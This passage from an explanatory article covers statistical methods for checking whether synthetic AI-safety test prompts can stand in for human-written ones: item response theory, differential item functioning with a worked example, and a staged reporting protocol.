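IRT can also reduce the number of prompts needed to test a model. For several benchmarks, about ten prompts, each chosen based on the model's earlier responses, were enough to estimate the full score well. But choosing those prompts first requires results from many models. When the researchers fitted the formula to random halves of their models without extra constraints, the 25 most discriminating AdvBench prompts in one half kept only 28% of their discrimination in the other. Constraints that discouraged extreme estimates raised this to 68%. A developer with five target models can't expect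 useful estimates for individual prompts.

### Differential item functioning

Two models that are equally safe overall should have about the same chance of responding safely to any given prompt. Differential item functioning (DIF) occurs when one group of test-takers has a higher chance of answering a question correctly than another group of the same ability. Educational testers check for DIF to find questions that favour, say, boys over equally able girls.

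Evidence could come from comparing how often equally safe models fail human-written and synthetic prompts on the same subject. If all these models fail 5% of the human-written self-harm prompts and 10% of the synthetic ones, the synthetic prompts may be harder but still test the same thing. A gap that is large for some of the models and absent for others is more worrying, because something besides safety must then affect the results.

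The obvious groups to compare are models from the generator's own family and all other models. The generator's relatives might find its style more familiar. The Mantel-Haenszel method sorts models into bands of similar ability and compares the groups within each band. These are invented results for one synthetic self-harm prompt:

| Ability band | Generator's family, safe | Generator's family, unsafe | Others, safe | Others, unsafe |
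|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 6 | 4 | 10 | 20 |
| Higher | 9 | 1 | 21 | 9 |

For each band, the developer multiplies the first count by the last and divides by the number of models (40). These results sum to 3 + 2.025 = 5.025. Doing the same with the two middle counts gives 1 + 0.525 = 1.525. The ratio, 5.025/1.525 = 3.3, means the odds of a safe response are 3.3 times as high for the generator's family as for other models of similar ability.

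Even this large difference has a p-value of about 0.10, because one prompt and 80 models provide little data. The developer should look for a pattern across many synthetic prompts and run the same test on human-written ones. If the family has the same advantage on both sets, it may just be good at that subject.

The ability estimate also has to cover the same kind of request as the prompt being tested. When Stewart and colleagues matched OpenAI and Anthropic models on a single HarmBench score, 13 of the 398 prompts showed significant DIF. When they scored the three kinds of request separately, only one did. Many of the original 13 may have been flagged because the single score mixed different behaviours. But the separate scores came from the same prompts, so they could also have hidden real differences between the companies' models, a possibility the researchers say they can't rule out.

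### A reporting protocol

Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, suggests that readers of a safety evaluation ask what the researchers measured and what claims that supports. The table applies these questions to a synthetic prompt set, starting with the evidence that is easiest to collect. Before the first step, the developer should write down the intended use, the definition of a failure, and the largest acceptable difference.

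| Step | What to report | Claim it supports if the result is good |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Word and topic scores, with split-half and other baselines | The synthetic set's words and subjects are about as close to the reference set as more prompts from the same source would be |
| 2 | Equivalence tests, and the number of prompts in each severe category | Differences in subject are smaller than the stated margin, and no listed severe category is missing |
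| 3 | Blind expert ratings, with agreement statistics and results on decoys | The two sets have similar harms, intents and severity, and experts find them similarly realistic |
| 4 | One target model's failure rates by category, and a known-effect test | For this model, the synthetic set gives similar results and responds to the tested edits in the same way |
| 5 | Rankings and category results for several target models | The synthetic set can replace the reference set for comparing models like these |

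The first two steps need little beyond computing time if the prompts already have reliable category labels. The third step would take a total of 20 hours of expert time if three experts each spent one minute on each of 400 prompts.

Checking the scoring takes more work than running a target model. Anthropic recommends validating automatic graders against human experts, and a developer should do this separately for each prompt set because the grader may make more mistakes on one of them. In step 4, two experts could each check 100 responses to the original prompts and 100 to the edited prompts from each set, which would take about 27 hours in total at two minutes per response. In step 5, having both experts check 100 responses per set for each of five models would take about 67 hours.

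A developer can stop once the evidence supports their intended use. Someone who wants varied examples for a first look at a model's weaknesses may need only the first three steps, but a company that uses the synthetic set to choose between models needs the fifth. If the aim is to compare models and the steps disagree, the results on target models should usually count for more than the similarity scores, but the developer should publish both. None of the five steps shows how often a model will fail its real users, which requires evidence from real conversations.
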